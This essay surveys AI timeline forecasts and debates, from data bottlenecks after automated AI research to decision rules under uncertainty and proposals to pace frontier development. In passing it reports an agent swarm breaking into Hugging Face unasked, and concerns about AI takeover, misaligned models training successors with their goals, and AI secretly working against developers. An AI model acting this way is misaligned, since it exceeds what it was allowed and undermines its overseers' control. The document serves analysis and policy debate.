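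A common reply is that future AI will have much better sample efficiency, meaning it will need less data to learn a task. Reed answers that this does not help when the relevant data does not exist. For instance, nobody inside a data centre knows which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most, and finding out may require trying them at the front. Business decisions similarly depend on what customers will choose, which is not known until they have done so.

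He also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because the AI could not reliably tell whether its practice was working. He notes that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. An AI that improved itself against such tests could look superintelligent in the laboratory and then disappoint outside it. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

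Davidson accepts that a trained model transfers poorly to new tasks but argues that the method used to train it transfers well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, yet the program AlphaZero learned both games with the same algorithm. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. So an AI that was superhuman at research could invent a learning method at least as efficient as a person's, test it on many different digital tasks, and then apply it to real jobs.

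Collecting the data would then be fairly quick. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share their data for fear of helping competitors, but AI developers could offer each company an AI that only it could use. Davidson guesses that, in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the software explosion.

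Dwarkesh Patel gives a similar reply in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He points out that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. Even so, it does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between those two models.

Patel also paid for a comparison of training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did, but the gains in data came mainly from filtering and synthetic text, which require no expertise outside machine learning. This answers part of Reed's argument, but the comparison does not cover the later stages of training, for which companies increasingly pay specialists. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build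 financial models for its AI to learn from.

Davidson also expects a lack of data to slow the research itself. Today's AI learned current techniques from millions of explanations and programs written by people, but nobody will have written any about techniques that AI has just invented. AI will also have to produce training examples better than any human work it could copy. He thinks these problems would make each step longer, but progress would still accelerate because later steps would take less time than earlier ones. If every doubling in the table's top row took 50% longer, ten doublings would take 27 months. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

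Reed and Davidson mainly disagree about whether a learning method developed on digital tasks would work on jobs where feedback is slow or ambiguous. AlphaZero and the transformer are good precedents for methods that work across domains, but AlphaZero's games each have a clear winner, and people gathered large datasets to train transformers on images and sound. The Transformer article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* concludes that AI will probably need new approaches to match human sample efficiency. No one has developed such an approach yet, so Davidson's estimate of a year is a guess.

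### Tadepalli's objection and the 35–65% forecast

Tadepalli thinks many people read too much into METR's assessment because they overlooked this last step. The AI Futures Model treats the move from the Superhuman AI Researcher to top-expert-dominating AI as one more milestone of AI research. If that is right, any evidence that AI research is accelerating is also evidence that superintelligence is near. But people who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually dispute that link, because they think AI will be held back by things the companies don't control, such as data from other fields.

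METR studied progress towards automating AI research at one company, but not whether an automated researcher could learn everything else. So if someone believed in August that AI would stall before reaching general superintelligence, METR's findings give them no reason to change their mind. Tadepalli finds it plausible that hard-to-score work will be a bottleneck, though he says he hasn't thought about it enough to argue the case.

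He is right about the step itself, but METR's findings can still raise the overall probability. Suppose someone thought the Superhuman AI Researcher had a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and that, if it did, top-expert-dominating AI had a 30% chance of following by then. Multiplying the two gives an overall estimate of 6%. If METR's report leads this person to raise the first number to 70% and keep the second at 30%, the overall estimate rises to 21%.

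Lifland and colleagues put this probability at 35–65%, mainly because of METR's report. Two of their methods also forecast progress beyond the Superhuman AI Researcher. The filtered AI Futures Model has a median of February 2027 for that milestone, which leaves ten months to reach AGI, and Davidson's model allows about a year for the whole process if the software loop works.

These reasons depend heavily on the automated researcher arriving early in the year. The group's straight-line extrapolations put its arrival in July or September, which leaves only three to five months of the year. Greenblatt forecast in spring that going from parity to top-expert-dominating AI would typically take about 1.75 years.

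The forecast also requires high confidence in the last step. Someone who gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a 70% chance of arriving in 2027, and top-expert-dominating AI a 50% chance, must think that if the first arrives, there is a 71% chance the second follows before the year ends. If she then allows a one-in-three chance that missing data would delay the second past December, her 50% falls to about 33%. The lower end of the group's range therefore looks easier to defend than the upper end.

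The group's forecast is easier to defend because the milestone's test covers only remote jobs and allows three months of preparation. AI could pass before anyone had collected data for each job, as long as it could learn the jobs in those three months. Reed's drone example is therefore less of a problem for this forecast than his argument about managers and strategists, who work at a computer but may wait years to find out whether they were right.

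### The case for decades

The strongest case for a much longer wait combines limits on compute with limits on data. If experiment compute matters as much as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates, automated research speeds up progress only temporarily. The case also assumes that growth in chips slows around 2030 for lack of money, power or factories. AI then has to learn most occupations by working in them, and some of the results it needs to learn from are slow to arrive. If mastering a field takes five rounds of trial and error, and each round takes two years to show results, mastering it takes ten years however fast the AI thinks between rounds.

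Ord's estimate that a superintelligent newcomer might need up to 20 years of experience in some jobs is consistent with this. Reed expects superintelligence to arrive later than currently forecast and through "laborious, painful and expensive" deployment, though he gives no date.

The argument that AGI is decades away is weaker when it rests on limited compute than when it rests on the need for real-world experience. In most runs of METR's model, software becomes at least a thousand times more efficient by 2035, even though efficiency grows more slowly than exponentially. Slow research progress alone is therefore probably not enough to delay AGI until the 2040s. Learning from the real world would also have to remain slow, even for AI far more efficient than today's. That is quite plausible for medicine or military strategy, but less so for most office work.

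### What the CSET workshop could not settle

Experts with opposite expectations had already tried to find out why they disagreed. At the July 2025 workshop of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), people who held strong views fell mainly into two groups, according to Toner and colleagues. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of automation in mind:

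- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research and raises productivity tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. It soon overcomes any bottleneck.
- **Fizzle:** AI also does more and more of the research, but each round of effort yields too little to keep the acceleration going.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks, and the tasks it can't do limit the whole. The name comes from a rule about computer performance.
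- **Expanding pie:** People keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

Participants also disagreed about what would happen after full automation. Some thought it was obvious that an AI able to do AI research would succeed at most other things. Others thought it would need costly data collection and adaptation in every new field, or long periods of trial and error.

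Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the main dispute in advance, because each side can explain away results it did not expect. When AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics saw a sign of limited intelligence, while optimists blamed poor software tools that someone would soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, optimists expect this to speed up automation of the rest. Sceptics reply that the automated tasks were the easiest to describe and score.

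METR's later finding has the same problem. The explosion picture predicts a doubled pace at Anthropic, but the doubling also fits an expanding pie or the early part of a fizzle. Evidence about the last step could be more decisive. The workshop report suggests tracking whether sample efficiency improves as AI does more of the research, how useful training in simulation is for real work, and how well automated data collection works. If AI researchers produced large gains in sample efficiency on jobs they had never trained for, Reed's position would be much harder to defend.

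### What a delay would change

If AGI follows automated research within months, one or two companies will make most of the important decisions before the public sees the results. Davidson and his co-authors expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company. An explosion that also needed new chips and factories would spread power more widely, because many countries and industries supply them.

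Toner and colleagues point out that a lag of several years would give governments time to react. Reed thinks policymakers may in that case be wrong to focus on how AI companies use AI internally, because the important progress would come from using AI across the economy. Hospitals, manufacturers and armies would then have data that AI companies badly need, and could set conditions for sharing it. He thinks this matters especially for Europe, which has little chance of building superintelligence but a long record in science and industry.

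Smith has grown sceptical that debates about AI safety should centre on an intelligence explosion (*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). AI could become dangerous without one. Davidson expects companies to train the AI systems that do their research on cybersecurity, mathematics and software engineering, because those skills carry over well to AI research. A company could therefore have AI that hacks better than any human years before it has AI that can manage a business. If progress from automated AI research to AGI were slow, there would be more time to prepare for job losses than for cyberattacks.

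## How strongly the probability should drive decisions now

Two people can agree that AI has a 30% chance of taking over AI research by the end of 2028 and still be right to respond differently. The best response also depends on how much is at stake, how much an action would help if AGI came soon, what its downsides would be if AGI did not, and whether the person deciding can safely wait for better evidence.

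### A threshold for acting

Suppose an urgent measure brings a gain of G if timelines are short and a loss of L if they are long. If p is the probability of short timelines, the measure is worth taking on average when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L. Rearranging gives

p > L / (G + L)

Suppose a measure gains 3 if AGI arrives within two to three years and loses 1 if it doesn't. The measure is then worth taking if the probability of AGI is above 25%. On average, it loses 0.4 at a probability of 15%, gains 0.2 at 30%, and gains 1.4 at 60%. Raising the estimate from 15% to 30% therefore changes the decision, but raising it from 30% to 60% does not, even though the second increase is twice as large.

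Greenblatt's estimate for full automation by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to 26% in early 2026, just enough to cross this threshold. Clark's 60% would lead to the same decision. But if the gain were 2 instead of 3, the threshold would be 33%, and only Clark should act. For someone with Greenblatt's estimate, working out what the measure would achieve may be more useful than refining the probability.

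| Gain if timelines are short | Loss if they are long | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% |

The gain from an urgent measure also depends on how dangerous AGI would be. Someone who expects AGI to go well without intervention could reasonably reject a measure at a 60% chance of AGI within three years, while a more worried person would accept the same measure at 10%. So people who seem to disagree about when AGI will arrive sometimes actually disagree about how dangerous it would be.

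The rule works badly when the possible gain is enormous. If G includes the survival of humanity, the threshold falls so low that a tiny probability could justify nearly any sacrifice. 80,000 Hours (2026), a career-advice non-profit, considers the expected effects of its actions but does not take such calculations literally. It also tries not to break common-sense moral constraints in pursuit of a larger benefit. The rule is safer for ordinary measures whose costs people can roughly estimate, and it sets no threshold for measures that do some good whether or not AGI arrives soon.

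### Waiting for better evidence

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but people can often wait. Suppose waiting a year would reveal for certain whether timelines are short, and the measure would still achieve part of its gain after the delay. In the example, acting now at 30% is worth 0.2. Waiting avoids any loss and is worth 30% of the remaining gain, so it is better if that gain, originally 3, is still more than 0.67. At 60%, acting now is worth 1.4, and waiting is better only if the remaining gain is more than 2.33. A rise from 30% to 60% can therefore be a good reason to stop waiting, even though acting now is better than never acting at both probabilities.

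Real evidence is seldom so clear. Even METR's assessment of Anthropic left a wide range of possible speed-ups. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until AI is about to transform the world, when only hurried and crude responses will be possible.

Expert opinion can also change faster than plans can. While Wiblin was finishing a video about why experts' timelines had lengthened, experts were already changing their minds because of new coding agents. An organisation that had reorganised around the later dates would have had to start again within months. It is better to decide beforehand which results would change a plan, and to prepare in ways that keep options open. For example, a government can train staff and draft emergency rules long before it knows whether it will need them.

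### Planning mainly for the short case

Some people think the possibility that AGI arrives soon should dominate planning because it leaves so little time to act. Jurkovic (2024) combined his own advice with ideas from about 50 workshop participants in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*. He argued that the only work that matters is what people must finish before AGI arrives, since AGI can do the rest.

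He therefore advised readers to skip intermediate steps. He said someone planning to spend a year at an unimportant company to gain credentials should consider applying to an AGI company straight away, and researchers outside AGI companies should multiply the importance of their work by the probability that one of those companies will use it. Because he expected governments to require security clearances, he also recommended staying out of debt and limiting unnecessary foreign contacts. But he warned against working unsustainable hours, because people would need good judgement later.

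Jurkovic still stood by the recommendations in February 2026, when his median for AGI had moved to the end of 2029. METR's report later led him to move it back to 2027. Most of the advice holds for either date, because making a yearly plan and looking after one's health are sensible in both cases. Skipping a qualification is riskier, since the disadvantage of not having it grows with every year without AGI. Jurkovic accepted that some work for longer timelines was worthwhile, but thought people should give it less weight than if AGI were 20 years away.

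In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, asked what a company should do if it expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months. He argued that it must at least protect its models from theft and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not secretly working against its developers. He assumed that researchers would have only better versions of their current tools, because two or three years might not bring a breakthrough.

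Hobbhahn thought his own plan was nowhere near sufficient and wanted companies to publish theirs so that outsiders could criticise them. He argued that even people whose median forecasts are later should give his dates a probability above 10%, and that this was enough to require a plan. This is easy to defend because writing a plan takes very little effort compared with the risk of reaching AGI without one. Carrying out the plan could take far more, so each demanding part needs its own probability threshold.

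### Whether people have more influence if AGI comes early

The case for planning around early dates is stronger if the same work does more good when AGI comes soon. In that case, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each contributes a larger share, and they know roughly which companies and techniques matter. But with more time, people can gain money, knowledge and senior positions, and may then achieve much more.

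Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill compare these effects in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They consider full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each date, they estimate "leverage", which is how much good an effort would do if that date were correct, regardless of how likely the date is.

The leverage of work to prevent an AI takeover depends on how much the work reduces the risk and how good the future would be without a takeover. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the second part by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding several other failures, such as a tiny group seizing power or a catastrophic war. On a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future, Taylor's result was 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and MacAskill's results were 0.044 and 0.068. Both therefore think preventing a takeover is worth more in the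 2035 case, by about 30% for Taylor and 50% for MacAskill, mainly because an early, fast transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. The value falls again for 2045, when they expect authoritarian countries to have more influence.

On MacAskill's figures, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 case. According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers, who can start at once, plausibly have enough extra influence in the 2027 case to make up for this difference. Funders probably do not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before new projects can grow. For efforts to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, the note tentatively favours the 2045 case, because humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover by then.

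A decision also has to account for how likely each date is. Suppose a researcher thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2035, and accepts that success is worth 1.5 times as much in 2035. She should concentrate on the 2027 case only if she could reduce the risk more than twice as much in that case as in the 2035 case, because 0.4 × 1.5 / 0.3 = 2.

These estimates are weak evidence about the true numbers. Forethought calls the note rough and says the estimates could easily have favoured the short case if made on another day. The sorting of projects is more reliable because it depends mainly on how long each one takes. Outreach to school pupils, support for candidates for state office and a safety research community in China all need years to produce results. Detailed plans using existing techniques are most valuable if AGI comes soon.

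### Spreading effort across dates

Ord agrees that work on preparing for AGI to arrive soon is more concrete and more neglected, but he told Wiblin that he rejects blanket advice to choose projects that produce results within a year or two. Institutions, treaties and basic research take longer, and his wide range of possible dates for AGI leaves a good chance that there will be time for them.

The chance that transformative AI arrives soon reduces the value of a long project less than people might expect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, and early in 2026 he gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. The book would then keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. At a 60% chance, it would keep only 40%, so its value before this discount would have to be at least two and a half times that of a quick project for it to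 be the better choice. Some people do have one option that is that much better than their other options.

Whether some other projects make sense at all depends on when AGI arrives. Ord gives the example of building a European alternative to American AI. There is no point in attempting it if AGI is two years away, but it could be the most important project of all if AGI is ten years away.

Diminishing returns are another reason to spread effort. Suppose 100 researchers must divide themselves between the short and long cases, and the benefit in each case grows with the square root of the number working on it. If the short case deserves 60% of the weight after accounting for probability and leverage, the best division is about 69 to 31. If every extra researcher were as useful as the last, all 100 should work on the short case.

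Individual researchers don't have to split their time between timelines. Ord prefers people to specialise while the community as a whole covers a range of dates, and his main worry is that everyone will plan for the same one. It is hard to tell whether that is happening. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests analysing how much of the AI safety community's effort goes towards each timeline. Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk, unlike governments, may do too little to prepare for AGI arriving late.

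### When most of the evidence comes from companies

Others argue that forecasts of near-term AGI should not shape policy while so much of the evidence for them comes from companies that benefit when people believe them. Hobbhahn concedes that AI companies have some incentive to exaggerate, but he still gives their forecasts considerable weight because they learn about advances first and several people who left the companies still expect AGI soon. Former employees have less to gain from exaggerating, though they may still share their old colleagues' assumptions.

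Distrust of the companies' evidence should lower the probability of short timelines, but may still leave it high enough to justify some measures. Suppose an official would give short timelines 40% if the evidence is sound and 10% if it is not, and thinks both equally likely. Her overall probability is then 25%, which is enough to justify a measure with a threshold of 10% but not one with a threshold of 50%. Distrust is therefore a better reason to hold off on expensive measures than to forgo cheap preparation. It also makes independent assessments more valuable, because they could move her estimate towards 40% or 10% before she decides on expensive measures.

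### The cost of false alarms

People who prepare for events with a 25% probability should expect three out of four not to happen. In the example with a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, one success offsets the losses from three false alarms. So if AGI doesn't arrive by a given date, that alone doesn't show that preparing for it was a mistake.

But the loss of 1 may not include damage to credibility. If a false alarm halved the effect of a later, correct warning, and this added 1.5 to the loss, the total would be 2.5 and the threshold would rise from 25% to 45%. Ord expects some such damage in 2027, because many people have heard of *AI 2027* and mistook an illustrative scenario for a firm prediction. Forecasters can limit the damage by giving a probability along with the date and, if they believe the date will probably pass without AGI, by saying so in advance.

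A mistaken policy can also do direct harm. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Limiting AI to a few approved developers, for instance, could concentrate power and leave society more dependent on them. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer making society more resilient to many kinds of harm. This approach would do less harm if the fear proves unfounded, but it may be too weak if a single company is about to automate its research.

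### Choices that are hard to undo

An urgent measure should require a higher probability of near-term AGI if it is irreversible. A foundation that spends its whole endowment by 2028 has nothing left for 2035, but a student who takes a leave of absence can usually return.

Compromises, too, can be hard to undo. Ord told Wiblin that he worries about companies giving up their principles to please whoever holds political power, and about AI safety advocates doing the same to please the leading companies. These compromises make sense only if those politicians and companies are still in charge when AGI arrives. A government that joins a race because it expects AGI within two years may also prompt its rivals to race, and they might not stop when the forecast turns out to be wrong.

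Delay can have equally permanent effects. If a company puts off improving its security and a foreign government steals an advanced model, the company cannot take it back. Favouring reversible choices can therefore mean acting early, particularly on measures the company can relax later, such as better security.

### Who should act on which case

Governments can prepare for several possible AGI arrival dates at once, and people expect them to guard against unlikely disasters. If the chance of AGI within two to three years is 10%, governments have good reason to plan for it while continuing slower work on treaties and institutions.

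AI companies have the best evidence and the most control over what happens. A company that tells investors or officials that AGI is near should have its own safeguards ready by the date it forecasts. But a company bears most of the cost of slowing down or spending more on safety, while other people receive most of the benefit. If it bore the whole loss of 1 but received only a tenth of the gain of 3, its probability threshold for acting would be 77% instead of 25%. Even a company that believes its own forecasts may therefore do too little unless governments change its incentives.

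Funders can keep reserves for later, and if Taylor and MacAskill are right, funders will have much of their influence closer to 2035. They can still pay experienced people now to work on the possibility that AGI arrives within two to three years.

How much individuals should act on short timelines depends largely on their career stage. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told the organization in May 2026 that someone with ten years' experience in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Meanwhile, the problem becomes less neglected as more people join. He thinks most people should plan for AGI arriving somewhat later than in the shortest scenario, and that people with established careers can focus more on that scenario.

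How likely AGI must be to justify working on AI now depends on how much a person's influence would grow if they waited. As an invented example, suppose that working on AI now is worth 3 if AGI arrives within ten years and 1 if it arrives later. A student could instead spend ten years building her influence, which is worth 10 if AGI arrives later and nothing if it arrives sooner. She should start now only if the chance of AGI within ten years is above 75%. For a senior official whose influence would grow only by half, waiting is worth 1.5 if AGI arrives later, and the threshold is about 14%. If both put the chance at 50%, the official should start now and the student should build her influence first.

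Most people cannot change jobs to work on AI risk. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, suggests that they talk to friends and colleagues, post their views online and contact their elected representatives. He thinks public pressure could affect the outcome more than the AI companies do. One person's effect is small, but a letter takes little effort, and someone can think it worth sending without believing that AGI is probable by 2028.

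### 80,000 Hours' change of strategy

80,000 Hours made this kind of decision in 2025. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but still covered many others. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it announced that nearly all its new effort would go towards AI. Its three main reasons were that AGI by 2030 was "plausible", few people were working on the risks, and laws and norms were not yet settled. It did not claim that AGI by 2030 was probable, and the threshold rule does not require that.

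The organisation called the change a bet that might fail, and it limited some of the losses by keeping its existing articles online, continuing to list jobs outside AI with a higher bar for inclusion, and going ahead with a general career book. But it planned little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI and acknowledged that those fields would become more neglected, so people who work on other problems bear some of the losses.

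In an online comment, untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to commit to returning to its broader focus if short timelines proved wrong. The trigger could be AI investment falling below a set amount, or models not passing a chosen benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had already said it would look for signs that the strategy was failing and revisit its priorities after 2025. In its May 2026 strategy document, it keeps its focus on AI and says this would change if AI were no longer the most pressing problem, but it gives no date or test. A specific test would be useful because an organisation that has hired and planned around AI may be slow to recognise evidence against its strategy.

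80,000 Hours has grown since the change. Its *Half-year update* reports that it reached 50 staff and that a survey of 91 employers found about 181 new placements from its job board. Its video about an incident with the chatbot Grok had over three million views. Visits to its website fell in late 2025, which it attributes mainly to a cut in marketing. The site also still includes causes other than AI. In September 2026, the menu on *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed factory farming, global health and climate change among the core problems.

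The strategy also stayed in place as forecasts moved later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. That was reasonable, since AGI by 2030 remained plausible throughout. The May 2026 document says only that AI able to do most economically valuable cognitive tasks is likely by 2040 and possible much sooner. A footnote explains that 80,000 Hours chose this cautious wording so that the document would not become outdated, and that it is not the organisation's current forecast.

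It is too early to say whether the bet has worked. To judge it, we would need to estimate how many people moved into useful AI work because of the change and how much other causes lost. The placement figures don't measure either, since the job board also lists work outside AI and some of the people placed would have found their jobs anyway.

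## Slowing or pausing frontier development if the probability is high

The largest decision that depends on these forecasts is whether to slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues, who expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, call it "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier development or at least slow it substantially. They argue that companies are not on track to align such a system and would then use it to build its successors. A misaligned system could train the next model to share its goals. The group also thinks China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model.

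Anthropic's chief executive reached a milder conclusion in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

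Slowing down helps only if people can use the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so researchers had little to study. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he believes one or two more years of such work could greatly reduce the risk. His view depends on how quickly alignment research can advance, and nobody has shown that two years would be enough.

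People in the industry call slowing without stopping "pacing". Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

### The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States

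Lifland and colleagues would ideally like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, explains how the US government could start alone. It proposes a pause, then either compute quotas or an age limit on the AI that companies use for research, and eventually a ceiling on risk.

| Rule | What companies must do | Who checks, and how | How long it lasts |
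|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Use all their compute to serve outside customers | Auditors with staff-level access look for training or experiments | Until rules that allow training to resume are ready |
| Compute quotas | Give at least 70% of compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish | Auditors check compute records; government tests measure capability | Government adjusts the quotas as capability changes |
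| Age limit | Use only AI that finished training at least nine months ago for AI research | Auditors look at what each model is doing | Indefinitely, with newer models becoming available as they age |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the estimated risk of existential catastrophe below a limit, such as 1% a month | Several outside assessors estimate the risk for each company | Government changes the limit with the evidence, including evidence about China |

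The group thinks the government could impose the pause with almost no preparation. Companies could not train new frontier models, but staff could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

The quotas would leave 5% of compute for making AI more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of everything they did with the safety quota. A company that used the safety quota to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But a company might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start with a safety quota of about 5%, allow some secrecy, and raise the quota once the arrangement worked.

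The age limit acts directly on the feedback loop in which each new model helps build the next. It would slow progress most if automated research would otherwise accelerate quickly. People who doubt that research would accelerate would lose little by accepting the rule, because on their view it would have little effect.

The group illustrates its risk ceiling with an example in which moving at full speed from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI takes 1.5 years and carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover. It guesses that regulation could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, each could run a risk of roughly 1% a month, and their combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months. The group calls this limit "enormously high". For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per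 flight hour.

The group considers a risk ceiling the best rule in principle because a good one would reward companies for choosing safer methods as well as for slowing down. It also depends more on judgement than the other rules do. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. A compute quota is cruder but harder to abuse, since the same percentage applies to everyone.

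In August, the group was confident that aggressive pacing should start around the Automated Coder milestone. Some members thought starting immediately would clearly be good, while others thought it would be neutral or only slightly good. Their November call for urgent action therefore depends largely on their new forecast, and someone who still accepts their August dates could reasonably prefer a trial of the quotas.

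### A cap on research compute from January 2027

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a version that could start sooner. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who started it and how many chip-hours it used. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they helped make AI more capable. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. In a hypothetical example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%.

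One estimate is that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027, down from 64%, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. Greenblatt's formula helps explain why such a deep cut might gain so little time. If experiment compute fell in proportion, by a factor of 4.3, and research labour stayed the same, methods would still improve at about 52% of their previous rate. Researchers working 3.3 times as fast would restore the old pace. The real effect should be larger, because the cap also limits the compute available for running AI researchers and training models.

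Larsen and Dean think one year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up something that lasts longer.

### Plan A, an agreement with China

*AI 2040*, a scenario from AI Futures Project, describes the group's preferred long-term arrangement. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. All AI research becomes public, so each country can see what the others are doing, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. AI development then proceeds slowly under shared limits, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group stresses that this is a recommendation, not a prediction.

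Under such a deal, countries would still have a lot of computing power, and if they abandoned the deal, they could switch that power back to AI research, which could cause very fast progress. The plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a form of deterrence that puts each side's computing power at risk if the deal collapses.

An international agreement could gain years or even decades, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain only about a year alone. Plan A, the group's scenario for such an agreement, needs a treaty, reliable inspection and the consent of rival governments. Its date of 2029 would be too late if the group's own 2027 forecast is right, so the group wants a similar agreement soon.

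### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposes that each frontier company first give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but companies would have to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and the evaluators would have to confirm that they had.

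Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that the company has since begun working with evaluators. He also outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks companies can build AI safely if they go slowly enough, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on course to build it safely, which is the main reason their plan is stricter than his. Amodei's plan is easier for companies to accept, but much depends on how strict its speed limits are.

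### Limits on training compute

The computing power used in a single training run is the easiest thing to limit, because large runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, and that such rules are based on the assumption that scale is the main source of new capabilities.

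Anthropic's paper of 4 December 2026 weakens that assumption. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would not have stopped them. He adds that algorithmic progress has contributed most to recent growth in capabilities, though compute may still be the most important resource for AI research.

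An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so about 29,000 of them could complete 10^26 operations in 100 days. If training methods became five times as efficient each year, the starting rate in Thomas Kwa's model for METR, about 5,800 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time a year later. Inspectors enforcing an agreement to limit training would have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips, or the agreement would have to keep lowering its threshold.

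This is a particular problem for Plan A, under which research is made public on the assumption that governments can monitor any computing cluster large enough to misuse it. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that this assumption may soon fail, or already has. Vladimir Nesov points out in a forum reply that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. A compute threshold could therefore still be one part of a regime, but not the main limit.

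### Limits on experiment compute

A cap on research compute slows the discovery of better methods, while a training threshold does not. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if governments delay only training runs, companies will keep improving their methods and build up a "software overhang". Progress could then jump when training resumes, and China could steal the unused methods in the meantime.

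Karthik Tadepalli attributes about 36% of Anthropic's acceleration to additional research compute, which strengthens the case for this kind of limit. If he is right, a government could reverse part of the acceleration by limiting compute, which auditors can count, without having to measure how much AI helps researchers. The cap would also reduce the benefit of making researchers faster, because they would have to wait longer for experiments. But his finding also makes a slowdown somewhat less urgent, since acceleration from extra compute is harder to repeat.

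### Limits on measured capability

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests limiting what models can do instead, using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text it did not see in pretraining. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure as if it had to pick from eight equally likely options. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

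Such a limit could take effect quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) use results OpenAI published for 13 models to calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. By this measure, OpenAI now makes what used to be a year's progress in less than two months.

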